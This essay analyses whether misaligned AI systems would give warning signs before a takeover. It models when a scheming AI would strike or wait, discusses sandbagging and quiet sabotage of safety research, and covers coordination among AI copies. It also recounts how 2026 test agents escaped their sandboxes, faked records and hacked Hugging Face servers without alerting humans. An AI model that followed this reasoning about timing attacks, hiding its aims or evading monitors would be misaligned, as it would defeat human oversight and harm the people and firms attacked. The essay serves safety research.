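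An escaped AI system may find less spare computing power than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes how the price of access to the best systems could rise. If every chip is in use, an escaped system must outbid paying customers or steal capacity that somebody will miss. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues that a company with human-level AI could outbid everyone else because it could turn rented computing directly into revenue. An escaped system with a human front might do the same. But buying up servers during a shortage would raise prices and annoy other customers, which would be easier to notice than using idle machines.

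A world with few AIs would also give people fewer early mistakes to learn from. At one visible attempt per million copies per year, a thousand copies would produce one attempt every thousand years. But people could watch a thousand copies far more closely than 300 million, and a single attempt might get attention that 300 scattered ones would not.

### Would the warnings be enough?

Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would be enough, and he bases this doubt on a comparison with revolutions. Rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and join in once they see a real chance of winning together. Beforehand, the authorities see only the exceptions who attack anyway. If people caught a hundred AI systems stealing, those might be a hundred faulty copies or the hundred least patient members of a hostile population of millions, and people could not tell which from the number alone.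 The comparison assumes that AI systems can recognise a doomed attack and can tell whether others would join them, and both assumptions are open to question.

One reader of the essay replied that humans could also go from not fighting to fighting. The reader argued that people in civil wars have many competing interests, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for virtually everyone and so give them a reason to unite against it. The reader did not think this was a strong objection, given humanity's mixed record on global problems.

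The reply is convincing about open conflict, and people might not even need to be unanimous. If most AI systems ran in a few places, the companies and governments that controlled those places could switch most of them off. But by the time of open conflict in Karnofsky's story, the headquarters is already safe from shutdown. Unity would help most earlier, when people had seen a few thefts and a strangely profitable firm and still had to agree on what these meant. They would also have competing interests, because some would be making money from the AI systems and others would have accepted the systems' promises.

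The response to warnings in September 2026 was divided. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* summarises interviews from July 2025 in which Karnofsky said that too many of the people building AI genuinely want to race. He rejects the idea that they would all like to slow down but feel forced to race. People can disagree about a future danger more easily than about an attack in progress, so they might still unite, but probably late.

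Karnofsky doesn't date the stages of his story, but in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) he imagines months or years between near-human-level systems and very powerful ones that advance science quickly. If he is right, a takeover by systems of roughly human ability would have to happen in that period.

| | Many AIs in wide use | Few AIs, plentiful computing power |
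|---|---|---|
| Failed escapes | Likely, and perhaps frequent, from systems that malfunction or act too soon; each looks like an isolated fault | Rare, because few systems exist to make mistakes; a single success could be enough |
| Partial escapes | Likely, as rogue deployments inside companies or on servers that human allies rent | At least one, which starts with a break-in and then resembles an ordinary business |
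| Visible coordination | Possible early on, if people intercept messages between systems; unmistakable once open conflict starts | Little at first, because only a few copies are involved; later, very large purchases of computing power |
| Capability jumps | None needed in ability; a sudden and public jump in the number of copies | None needed in ability; a jump in the number of copies that stays hidden until it is very large |
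| Time from first sign to defeat | Probably months to years, with the clearest signs near the end | About two years if copies double monthly, but only a few months after the operation becomes conspicuous |

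## Would an AI that might lose strike early or wait?

A failed takeover attempt would be one of the clearest warnings people could get, but it can happen only if an AI system tries while it can still lose. Whether a system would try depends mostly on what it expects to gain by waiting. The superhuman account assumes that a system loses almost nothing by waiting, so it can hold off until victory is nearly certain. A system of roughly human ability may lose more. Its developer might replace it next month with a stronger system that has different goals, so a poor chance today could be the best it will ever have.

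### When trying beats waiting

Suppose that a misaligned system would win with probability $p$ if it tried to take over now. Let $V$ be the value it places on winning, $C$ the value it places on trying and getting caught, and $W$ the value it places on waiting (the same letter stood for warning time earlier, but the two are unrelated). On average an attempt is worth $pV + (1-p)C$ to the system, so it does better by trying when

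$$pV + (1-p)C > W.$$

Subtracting $C$ from both sides and dividing by $V - C$, which is positive for any system that would rather win than get caught, gives

$$p > \frac{W - C}{V - C}.$$

If we set $V = 1$ and $C = 0$, the threshold is $W$. If waiting is worth 0.8 to a system, perhaps because it expects to be much stronger in a few years, it holds back until $p$ passes 80%. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon might put $W$ at 0.1. It would then try as soon as $p$ passes 10%, and an attempt at that point fails about nine times in ten.

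$W$ includes everything the system could get by not attacking now, such as a better chance later, a successor with the same aims, or a tolerable existence under human control. If getting caught were much worse for the impatient system, say $C = -1$, its threshold would rise from 10% to 55%. People would then see fewer attempts, but those attempts would be more likely to succeed. If developers responded to a caught system with only light retraining, $C$ might be nearly as high as $W$. At $C = 0.09$, the same system would try even if its chance of success were only about one in ninety.

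### How often would the first attempt fail?

An example with made-up numbers shows how much patience matters. On a gradual path, developers build five generations of misaligned systems, whose chances of winning are 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. On a sudden path, they build only two, with chances of 5% and 99%. Before the last generation, impatient systems attempt a takeover with probability 0.3 in each generation, while patient systems wait. The last generation always tries.

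Take the impatient systems on the gradual path. The first generation tries with probability 0.3 and then fails 95% of the time. The second generation can make the first attempt only if the first generation held back, which has probability 0.7, and so on. The chance that the first attempt fails is

$$0.3(0.95) + 0.7(0.3)(0.80) + 0.7^2(0.3)(0.60) + 0.7^3(0.3)(0.40) + 0.7^4(0.20) \approx 0.63.$$

The same method gives the other three figures.

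| Chance that the first attempt fails | Impatient systems | Patient systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual path | 63% | 20% |
| Sudden path | 29% | 1% |

A slow rise in ability leaves more time for a failed attempt but doesn't guarantee one, since patient systems on the gradual path fail less often than impatient systems on the sudden path. The failures also come at different points. Of the 63 percentage points in the top left, 45 come from the first two generations, which are still easy to beat. In the top right, any failure comes from a system that had an 80% chance of winning, so a later attempt might succeed.

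The table's results depend on its assumptions, and the 0.3 is arbitrary. The table also treats impatience as random, whereas a system that followed the rule above would consider its odds of success. If waiting were worth 0.1 to every system, the first generation on both paths would hold back, because its 5% chance of success is below that threshold. On the gradual path, the second generation would then try at 20% and fail four times in five. On the sudden path, no system would try early, and the chance of a failed first attempt would drop from 29% to 1%. A warning on a sudden path therefore requires a system that misjudges its odds or has almost nothing to lose.

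An unnoticed failure warns nobody. If people noticed only half of the failures, the 63% would become about 32%.

### Would replacement make a system desperate?

Developers regularly replace their AI systems, which seems to give a misaligned system a strong reason to act early. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris examine this situation in *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They define an early schemer as a system that works against its developer but has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete.

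It could still get some of what it wants through those successors. They might have similar aims by default. A later system that took over might reward the earlier one for its help. Or the earlier system might interfere with its successor's training so that the successor shares its aims. According to the essay, none of these is very promising. The developer failed to control the early system's aims, so it is unclear why that system would do better with its successor, especially as it would have to work in secret. A reward is uncertain because the two systems can't agree on terms beforehand.

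The most important possibility for the timing rule is that AI systems have similar aims by default. Suppose the next generation will have a 60% chance of winning. If the current system is 90% sure that the next one will share its aims, waiting gives those aims a $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ chance of winning, so it should pass up a 20% chance today. If it is only 10% sure, waiting gives them a 0.06 chance, so it should take the 20% chance. A system that cares about its own survival gains nothing from a successor that shares its aims, so it would be in a hurry in either case.

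Developers have some influence over whether an AI strikes early. Stastny and his co-authors suggest changing major parts of training, such as the data, from one generation to the next, so that misaligned systems are less likely to share aims. By the timing rule, this should also make an early attempt more likely. That could be a good trade if the early system is weak and people are watching it closely, but a bad one if it has a 40% chance of winning.

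### Would some system overrate its chances?

A system might also strike too soon by mistake. The blogger titotal (2024) makes this case in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a player in a staged *World of Warcraft* video who charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning its attack, and gets everyone killed. titotal argues that intelligent people can still be foolish about some things. Isaac Newton, for example, spent much of his time on alchemy and biblical numerology. An AI could likewise be superb at mathematics and poor at predicting how governments react, and a takeover plan depends on both.

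In titotal's first simulation, a thousand systems are secretly plotting, and each guesses how many years it must prepare to have, say, an 80% chance of winning. The guesses average 10 years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of 2. Each system attacks after the number of years it guessed. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, because the most overconfident system attacks first. With ten systems, it most often comes after 7.5 years, but the first attacker is still almost never ready. It has a decent chance of being ready only when there are three systems.

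This happens because each guess is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that none of $n$ independent guesses is too low is therefore $(1/2)^n$, which is one in eight for three plotters and about one in a thousand for ten.

Real systems would not all appear at once, so titotal also simulated releases spread over five years. In this simulation, the preparation a system actually needs falls from 10 years for the first version to 1 year for the last, and the standard deviation of the systems' guesses falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The early versions are the worst at judging their chances, and they are also released first.

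The plotters do win in one version of titotal's model. In that version, releases are spread over 50 years, the preparation needed for a takeover falls from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the systems' estimates falls from 10 years to a tenth of a year. An early system may wrongly think it needs only 75 years, but it is still preparing when a system released in the last few years correctly estimates that it needs about one year. When titotal cut the initial figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. Systems that badly underestimate the preparation needed give no warning if takeover looks hopeless even to them.

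These results depend heavily on the guesses being independent. Karnofsky's 300 million copies of one system would share the same trained parameters, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. If that system were realistic about its chances, there might be no copy overconfident enough to strike early. Different tasks and instructions would make their judgments vary somewhat, but for this purpose the copies are probably closer to one plotter than to 300 million. titotal expects thousands of very different systems and counts successive versions separately. That is reasonable if many developers build systems over several years, but less so if one company is far ahead.

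The simulations also don't model the attacks themselves, so they don't show whether the first attacker would fail badly or win anyway. With ten plotters, it has typically done about three-quarters of the preparation it needs. titotal grants that a system might wait until it was 99.999% sure, leaving enough margin for error that even a premature attack would probably succeed, but sees no reason to expect every system to be so careful. At the other extreme, a system that cared enough about an enormous prize might attack at odds of a million to one, although titotal doubts such fanatical systems will exist.

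If this is right, I would expect failed attacks to come in clusters, because each one changes the situation of any other system in hiding.

Once another AI is caught, a hidden system can expect people to tighten security and perhaps ban systems like it, so waiting is worth less. If the value of waiting, $W$, falls from 0.8 to 0.2, every hidden system with a chance of success between 20% and 80% now does better by attacking. titotal imagines a similar case in which an AI assigned to build a car factory is caught trying to build a secret biological factory in the basement, and several dozen apparently well-behaved systems then go rogue at once.

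Systems with short-term aims have even less reason to wait. A system that wants more computing power to finish today's task gains nothing from being stronger in three years. Among people who misuse AI, titotal argues, far more would like to rob Fort Knox than to rule the world, and robbing Fort Knox is easier. Small grabs for resources by AI systems should likewise come earlier and more often than takeover attempts. They would be real precursors, but catching one system stealing computing power for a task would reveal little about whether another was planning something larger.

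### Could a weak system keep up the pretence?

The timing rule assumes that a system can hide its aims while it waits. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted this in a 2015 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He considers a system that people teach to follow human values as it grows from below human level to human level, and that has little computing power left over after handling its teachers' requests. He argues that such a system would find it much easier to really have human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. Some writers call the alternative to Bostrom's treacherous turn a "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values gives itself away before it has learned to hide them.

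Goertzel builds on an argument by Richard Loosemore. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip even though it knows nobody meant this. Loosemore asks why such a system would not have ignored what people meant all along, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to stack two blocks. A system that did this would have failed its early tests and never become dangerous.

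This works against a system that is indifferent to what people mean, but not against one that is waiting for a better chance. Such a system has a good reason to stack the blocks correctly, since that keeps it running. Goertzel's point that lying takes extra computing power is more useful, but it depends on the system having little to spare. It is also weaker if the system has only one thing to hide and can otherwise behave exactly as an honest system would.

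In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests studying AI systems below human level to find out when they turn on their creators. The lies and escape attempts that Yudkowsky and Soares list from laboratory tests look like stumbles. They show that some systems hide things badly, but nobody can count the systems that went undetected.

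Even imperfect detection would affect the timing. Suppose a system could have an 80% chance of winning if it waits three years, but each year there is a 20% chance that people discover its aims and delete it. It survives all three years with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, so waiting gives it about a $0.51 \times 0.8 \approx 41\%$ chance of winning rather than 80%. It would do better to attack immediately if its current chance is above 41%. Better monitoring can therefore produce two kinds of warning, by exposing some systems and by pushing others to attack earlier, when they are more likely to lose.

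### Why it might still wait

Hubinger expects a deceptive system to wait. This view is easiest to defend if successive systems have similar aims, which could happen because developers often reuse data and methods that worked. A system that trusts its successors to want what it wants has little reason to risk striking early. His view is harder to defend if systems care about themselves, or if their aims vary a lot from one training run to the next. Nobody yet knows which of these descriptions fits future misaligned systems.

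A system with strong reasons to hurry may still not attack because its chances are too poor. Redwood Research's essay opens with a fictional example, a misaligned system called CoCo-Q that a company uses to automate its software engineering in March 2028. CoCo-Q finds several security holes in its data centre, but none offers a way to win that is worth the risk of getting caught. It never attempts a takeover, but it quietly sabotages research that might expose systems like it. In December the company replaces it with CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and CoCo-R's deployment eventually leads to a takeover.

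CoCo-Q shows that a weak AI has an important option besides striking or waiting. It can write insecure code, hold back its best ideas on safety, or help a later system get past its monitors. Each of these is less risky for it than an open attack and easier to pass off as an ordinary mistake. In this story, the AI is under real pressure to act before it is replaced, but there is still no visible failure. People would see one only if a system's chances were good enough to tempt it to attack but poor enough that it lost, and the jump from CoCo-Q to CoCo-R might skip that range.

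A more optimistic argument is that AI systems unable to win would rather compromise. Takeover attempts are risky, and people and companies with different aims and unequal power mostly trade instead of fighting. An AI system could earn a great deal by selling its work, and it might want to protect property rights because a stronger system could one day take its own property. In the timing rule, good lawful options raise $W$. If lawful trade is worth 0.5 to a system, it has no reason to attack when its chance of winning is below 50%.

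Critics reply that the compromise would last only as long as the system was weak. The system could obey the law while it gained money and trust, then break it once that was safe. Several systems that could plan together might also agree to divide the world among themselves and leave humans out. I think both sides can be right about different periods, since the same system might keep a bargain when its chance of winning is 30% and abandon it when the chance is 70%.

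 Until then, its good behaviour would look the same whether it was content with the bargain or waiting to break it.

The compromise argument also has a practical problem, because AI systems are not legal persons and can't rely on courts to enforce a contract. A system gains little from obeying the law if it cannot own what it earns and its developer can delete it at any time. The argument applies to such a system only if somebody offers it something in return.

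### Paying a system to confess

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose making that offer to early schemers, weak plotting systems that likely have no better option. A developer would promise a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. In return, the system would reveal that it is misaligned, for example by showing that it can reason in ways its monitors miss. It would also stop sabotaging safety research and report the security holes it knew about. The trustees could spend some of the money once the developer had checked part of the work. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could establish whether the system had kept its word.

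A small payment could be enough to persuade a system not to attack. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a system, it has a 10% chance of winning, and waiting is worth 0.06. It would attack, because attacking is worth 0.1. If the developer offers something worth 0.3 and the system thinks there is an even chance that the developer will pay, the deal is worth 0.15, which beats attacking. People would then learn about the misalignment without a takeover attempt. A system with an 80% chance of winning would turn the same offer down, so the proposal works best on the least dangerous systems, and its main use is to warn people about their successors.

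The hardest part is getting the system to believe the promise. Developers routinely tell AI systems false things in tests, and a system that admits to plotting gives away its secret before it is paid. The essay recommends keeping promises to AI systems now, to build a record, and setting up the foundation early. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later post on LessWrong, instead favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so neither has to trust a long-term promise. Quick payment would also suit the systems in the greatest hurry, because money held in escrow for years is worth little to a system with short-term aims.

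However, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Making deals with early schemers* notes that a bare confession would not convince sceptics, and suggests paying more for compelling evidence. The sceptics would have a point, because an offer of payment could also attract false confessions. A harmless system might accept the deal for no particular reason, or play the part of a plotter because its training data described such deals. A working attack on the developer's monitoring would be much harder to dismiss, because engineers could reproduce it.

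## Could many human-level AIs plan together without being noticed?

A takeover by human-level AIs would need huge numbers of them to act together. Human uprisings are the closest precedent, and several of the largest took almost everyone by surprise. A conspiracy on that scale could still be exposed if a message reached the wrong reader or a few rebels moved too soon.

### Why revolutions surprise people

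Karnofsky's comparison with civil wars relies on the idea that rebels hold back until enough others join. Granovetter (1978) made this idea precise in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defining a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, and thresholds differ because some people gain more from rioting or have less to fear from arrest.

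In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins and the riot ends there. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds are almost identical.

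More generally, let $F(x)$ be the share of the crowd whose threshold is at most $x$, and let $r_t$ be the share rioting at time $t$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25%. In a large crowd with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the formula gives a riot of about 4% of the people. With a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone riots. Someone who saw only the 4% riot could not tell how close the crowd was to a general one.

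In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so even well-informed people misjudge how much opposition there is. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of professing a view they don't hold. As the opposition grows, joining it gets safer, so each person who switches makes it easier for the next. A minor event can then bring down a government that seemed secure.

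Iran is his best-documented case. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

In 1991, Kuran applied the theory to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. Citizens who hid their opposition had misled everyone, including each other, about whether an uprising could succeed. According to Shelli Gimelstein's summary of his article, reproduced in the blog post *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991*, successful protests in one country encouraged people in the next, and each revolution took less time than the one before.

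There was visible unrest before these revolutions. Demonstrations had already begun in Iran when the CIA made its study, but the agency treated them as minor disturbances that the police could handle. Russia had seen strikes and peasant uprisings for years before February 1917. People could not tell which disturbance would spread. But Kuran chose cases that had surprised people, so they cannot show how often a plot fails before it gets that far.

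### How often do human plotters fail?

There are better numbers for coups, which resemble an AI takeover in that the plotters work inside the system they mean to overthrow. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to unseat a country's leader illegally. In 227 of these, the plotters succeeded, meaning they held power for at least seven days. The other 230 (50.3%) failed, even though plotters have good reason to wait for favorable odds.

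The true failure rate for conspiracies is probably higher, because the count includes only open attempts. For example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, but Powell and Thyne left the case out because nobody had yet tried to seize power. They excluded plots and rumours partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. If governments had stopped one real plot for every open attempt, about three-quarters of conspiracies would have failed.

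That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a warning. If AI takeover attempts failed as often as open coup attempts do, the first one would still have about an even chance of succeeding. AI plotters might also be better than soldiers at predicting what their fellow plotters will do.

### What changes when the plotters are copies?

Copies of one AI system share the same trained parameters, so they would probably have similar thresholds. If 100 copies each have a threshold of 30, meaning each acts only once 30 others have, none will go first and nothing happens. But if something sets off 30 at once, the other 70 follow. This prediction is an inference from Granovetter's model, and nobody has tested it on AI systems that want to take over.

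A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be rioting before they join. A human riot can stop at almost any size, depending on where there is a gap in the thresholds. For example, it stops at 40 people if one person has each threshold from 0 to 39 and nobody has a threshold of 40. Identical copies of an AI would share the same threshold, so either very few act or all of them do. This largely rules out the mid-sized, failed uprisings that would give the clearest warning.

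Accidents would still happen, because the copies do different tasks and their outputs are partly random. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that in the threshold model, a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the group's behaviour more predictable, because it then depends less on small differences in who is present. In the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, for example, someone with threshold 2 might join the window-breaker on a whim and restart the chain. But among 100 copies, a few random acts would not raise the number misbehaving from zero to 30, so people would see only isolated misbehaviour.

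Copies with a shared threshold would still need a message or a public event to know when to act. They would all have to interpret it in the same way, but a copy fixing payroll software sees very different things from a copy answering medical questions. Many AI agents also start each task with no memory of earlier ones. To follow a long plan, they would have to work it out again each time or leave notes, which people could find.

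Similarity between copies of an AI system also helps the developers monitoring them. A developer can put the same system through thousands of staged opportunities to rebel, and if one copy tries to, that is evidence about how every other copy would behave. The method works only if the system can't tell a staged opportunity from a real one, so it is most useful for systems that are not much better than people at spotting a trap.

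### Would similar systems all turn at once?

Hubinger and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued about this in 2020 in the comments on Hubinger's post on homogeneity. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be much alike. If the first was deceptive and its developer missed this in training, he thought, the deployed systems could fairly easily agree to turn on people at the same time and make sure nobody could undo it. This is part of why he expected no warning shot for deception. Shah thought warnings were the natural thing to expect.

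One disagreement was about whether the systems would have the same goals. Shah expected developers to start from similar designs but train them further on different data for different jobs, which could give them different goals. He added that even identical systems can come into conflict, for example if each copy has the goal of getting computing power for itself and must compete with the others for it.

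Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do many jobs, extra training mostly points it at a particular job without changing what it is after. He also gave several reasons to expect misaligned aims to match:

- Many systems will be exact copies.
- Developers will build new systems by further training old ones, which tends to preserve their aims.
- Repeating the same basic training process will tend to produce the same mistakes.
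- Misaligned systems that help to build their successors can pass on their aims.

Shah's main objection was that if a group of AI systems gradually gets better at plotting, it should at some point be good enough to try something but not good enough to avoid getting caught. He thought Hubinger was assuming that the group would jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. Shah saw no special reason to expect such a jump, because the usual arguments against sudden jumps in a single system's ability apply equally to a group.

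Hubinger denied that his argument required a jump in AI capabilities. He argued that if all the systems share the same aims and can coordinate, none of them has much reason to act before it is ready, even if it has a rival or will soon be replaced.

Another participant defended Hubinger with the example of a mutiny on a ship. Discontent can build gradually without any failed mutiny, because the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. The same could happen with AI if systems learned to hide their plans and judge their chances before they became able to take over. All these abilities could improve smoothly, and the first takeover attempt would still succeed.

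Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover attempt, but he didn't think this mattered much. He was thinking of smaller deceptions, such as an AI system that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money. People deceive each other all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, and he saw no reason why AI systems would wait. The other participant answered that the executive would retaliate and probably shut the system down, so a system with larger ambitions would leave the money alone.

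The threshold model supports Hubinger on the narrow point about jumps, because it shows that a group's behaviour can change suddenly even if no member's abilities do. The crowds whose thresholds have standard deviations of 12 and 13 are almost the same, but one has a small riot and the other a general one. Shah has the better case on small deceptions, which need no coordination and can help a system get something it wants now.

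For Hubinger to be right, the systems must share the same aims and keep them through training for different jobs. Almost every copy must also be good at hiding those aims and judging when to hold back. For Shah to be right, only some systems need to be clumsy, selfish or in a hurry, and somebody needs to notice them. Shah's conditions are easier to meet, so some warnings seem likely. A failed attempt at a coordinated takeover is much less likely, and Hubinger and Shah mostly agreed on that.

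Shah and Hubinger also meant different things by a warning. Shah was willing to count deception that developers caught during training, because it could persuade experts. Hubinger, who required real harm, compared caught deception to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory, and real harm to having Chernobyl as an example.

### Do separate AI agents cooperate unprompted?

Hubinger's argument depends on AI systems being able to find a common course of action without much help. Researchers have tested this in several experiments in small, harmless settings, but the systems they used are now well behind the best ones.

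In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put AI agents in charge of pricing for competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent was told to pursue its own firm's long-run profit. The agents could see past prices but could not message each other, and nobody told them to collude. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, which raised profits for all the firms. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on the prices.

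In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which they could give up some of their resources so that another agent received a larger amount. Agents could see how others had recently behaved, and successful strategies passed to later generations. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate much better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs with the same system.

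In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on a single name. A minority that kept using a different name could switch everyone to it if the minority was large enough.

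Separate agents can settle on an arrangement that benefits them all without being told to, and in the pricing experiment they did so without exchanging messages. But these agents played many rounds and learned from each one. Agents attempting a takeover that had to work the first time would get no practice rounds, so the experiments are better evidence for quiet cooperation on everyday tasks than for a sudden joint revolt. Agents have since coordinated outside such games, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

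### Which traces would remain?

Of the traces that joint planning could leave, messages depend most on how similar the AI systems are. Systems with different aims would have to find out who was willing to join and agree on how to divide the gains. If 1,000 agents sent ten messages each, and each message had a one in 10,000 chance of alerting somebody, the chance of at least one alert would be about 63%. An agent that disliked the plan could also report it. Copies with the same aims would have much less to discuss, and if they could all use the same public event as a signal to act, there might be no messages to intercept.

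Similar aims would not give the copies money or computing power. If they needed a headquarters of the kind Karnofsky describes, its purchases and electricity use would be just as visible whether or not the plotters were identical. A rogue deployment inside a company would avoid the purchases but still use computing power that the company could measure. Detection would be hardest if people had already put AI systems in charge of enough machinery and weapons, because the copies could then wait without making any suspicious purchases.

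Human helpers would leave traces in either case. Even if every AI copy had the same threshold, their human helpers would not, so a plot that needed many informed helpers would still risk one of them going to the police.

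## What do the AI break-ins of 2026 show about early warnings?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. It wanted to measure how well they could exploit security flaws, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that traces the agents' behaviour back to April. The same day, METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which concentrates on how the agents worked together and why. OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but asked them to look only at events between June 26 and July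 13. Nearly everything they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation argued that investigators should have the access and independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

### How 1,200 isolated agents found each other

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to obtain a secret string of characters called a flag. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden how capable the agents were. It launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research system that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6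 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of them have never been solved by any system. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent could spend days on an impossible task, which gave it time to look for another way to pass.

The agents ran in separate sandboxes but downloaded software from the same internal service. On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed signs of other agents in that service and left a request for ideas where they might see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

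The agents soon divided up the work. The one that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent became a leading coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents also settled on words for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, although they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

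### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. Most didn't think they could get away with submitting it. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

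Hundreds of agents instead spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. Some tried to replace the software they were meant to attack with an easier version. Others tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes.

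The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, because some agents looked there for private data that might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online. Early the next morning, it got one of the company's servers to disclose private information. About 20% of the agents on the message board were involved when this first succeeded, and the share soon passed 90%. Once they could run their own commands on one server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

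OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions, while Wijk and colleagues, an outside team, think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The team had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The team did not check the classifications closely, but its explanation better fits the fact that the agents already knew how to produce the flags.

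Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would be manipulating a real person. But such doubts rarely stopped the agents. The investigators found between three and six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human and none in which an agent tried, whereas a human conspiracy of 1,200 would probably have included at least one informer.

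The attack faded partly by accident. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble before any of this:

- On May 8, an agent tried to reach the internet through the shared software service because its task depended on web pages that it could not open. The attempt failed.
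- On May 12, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Others found notes like this the next day and began using them to communicate.
- On May 26, agents got onto the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service.
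- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and began fixing the weaknesses they had found.

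OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By the next day, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had found another way through it to the internet.

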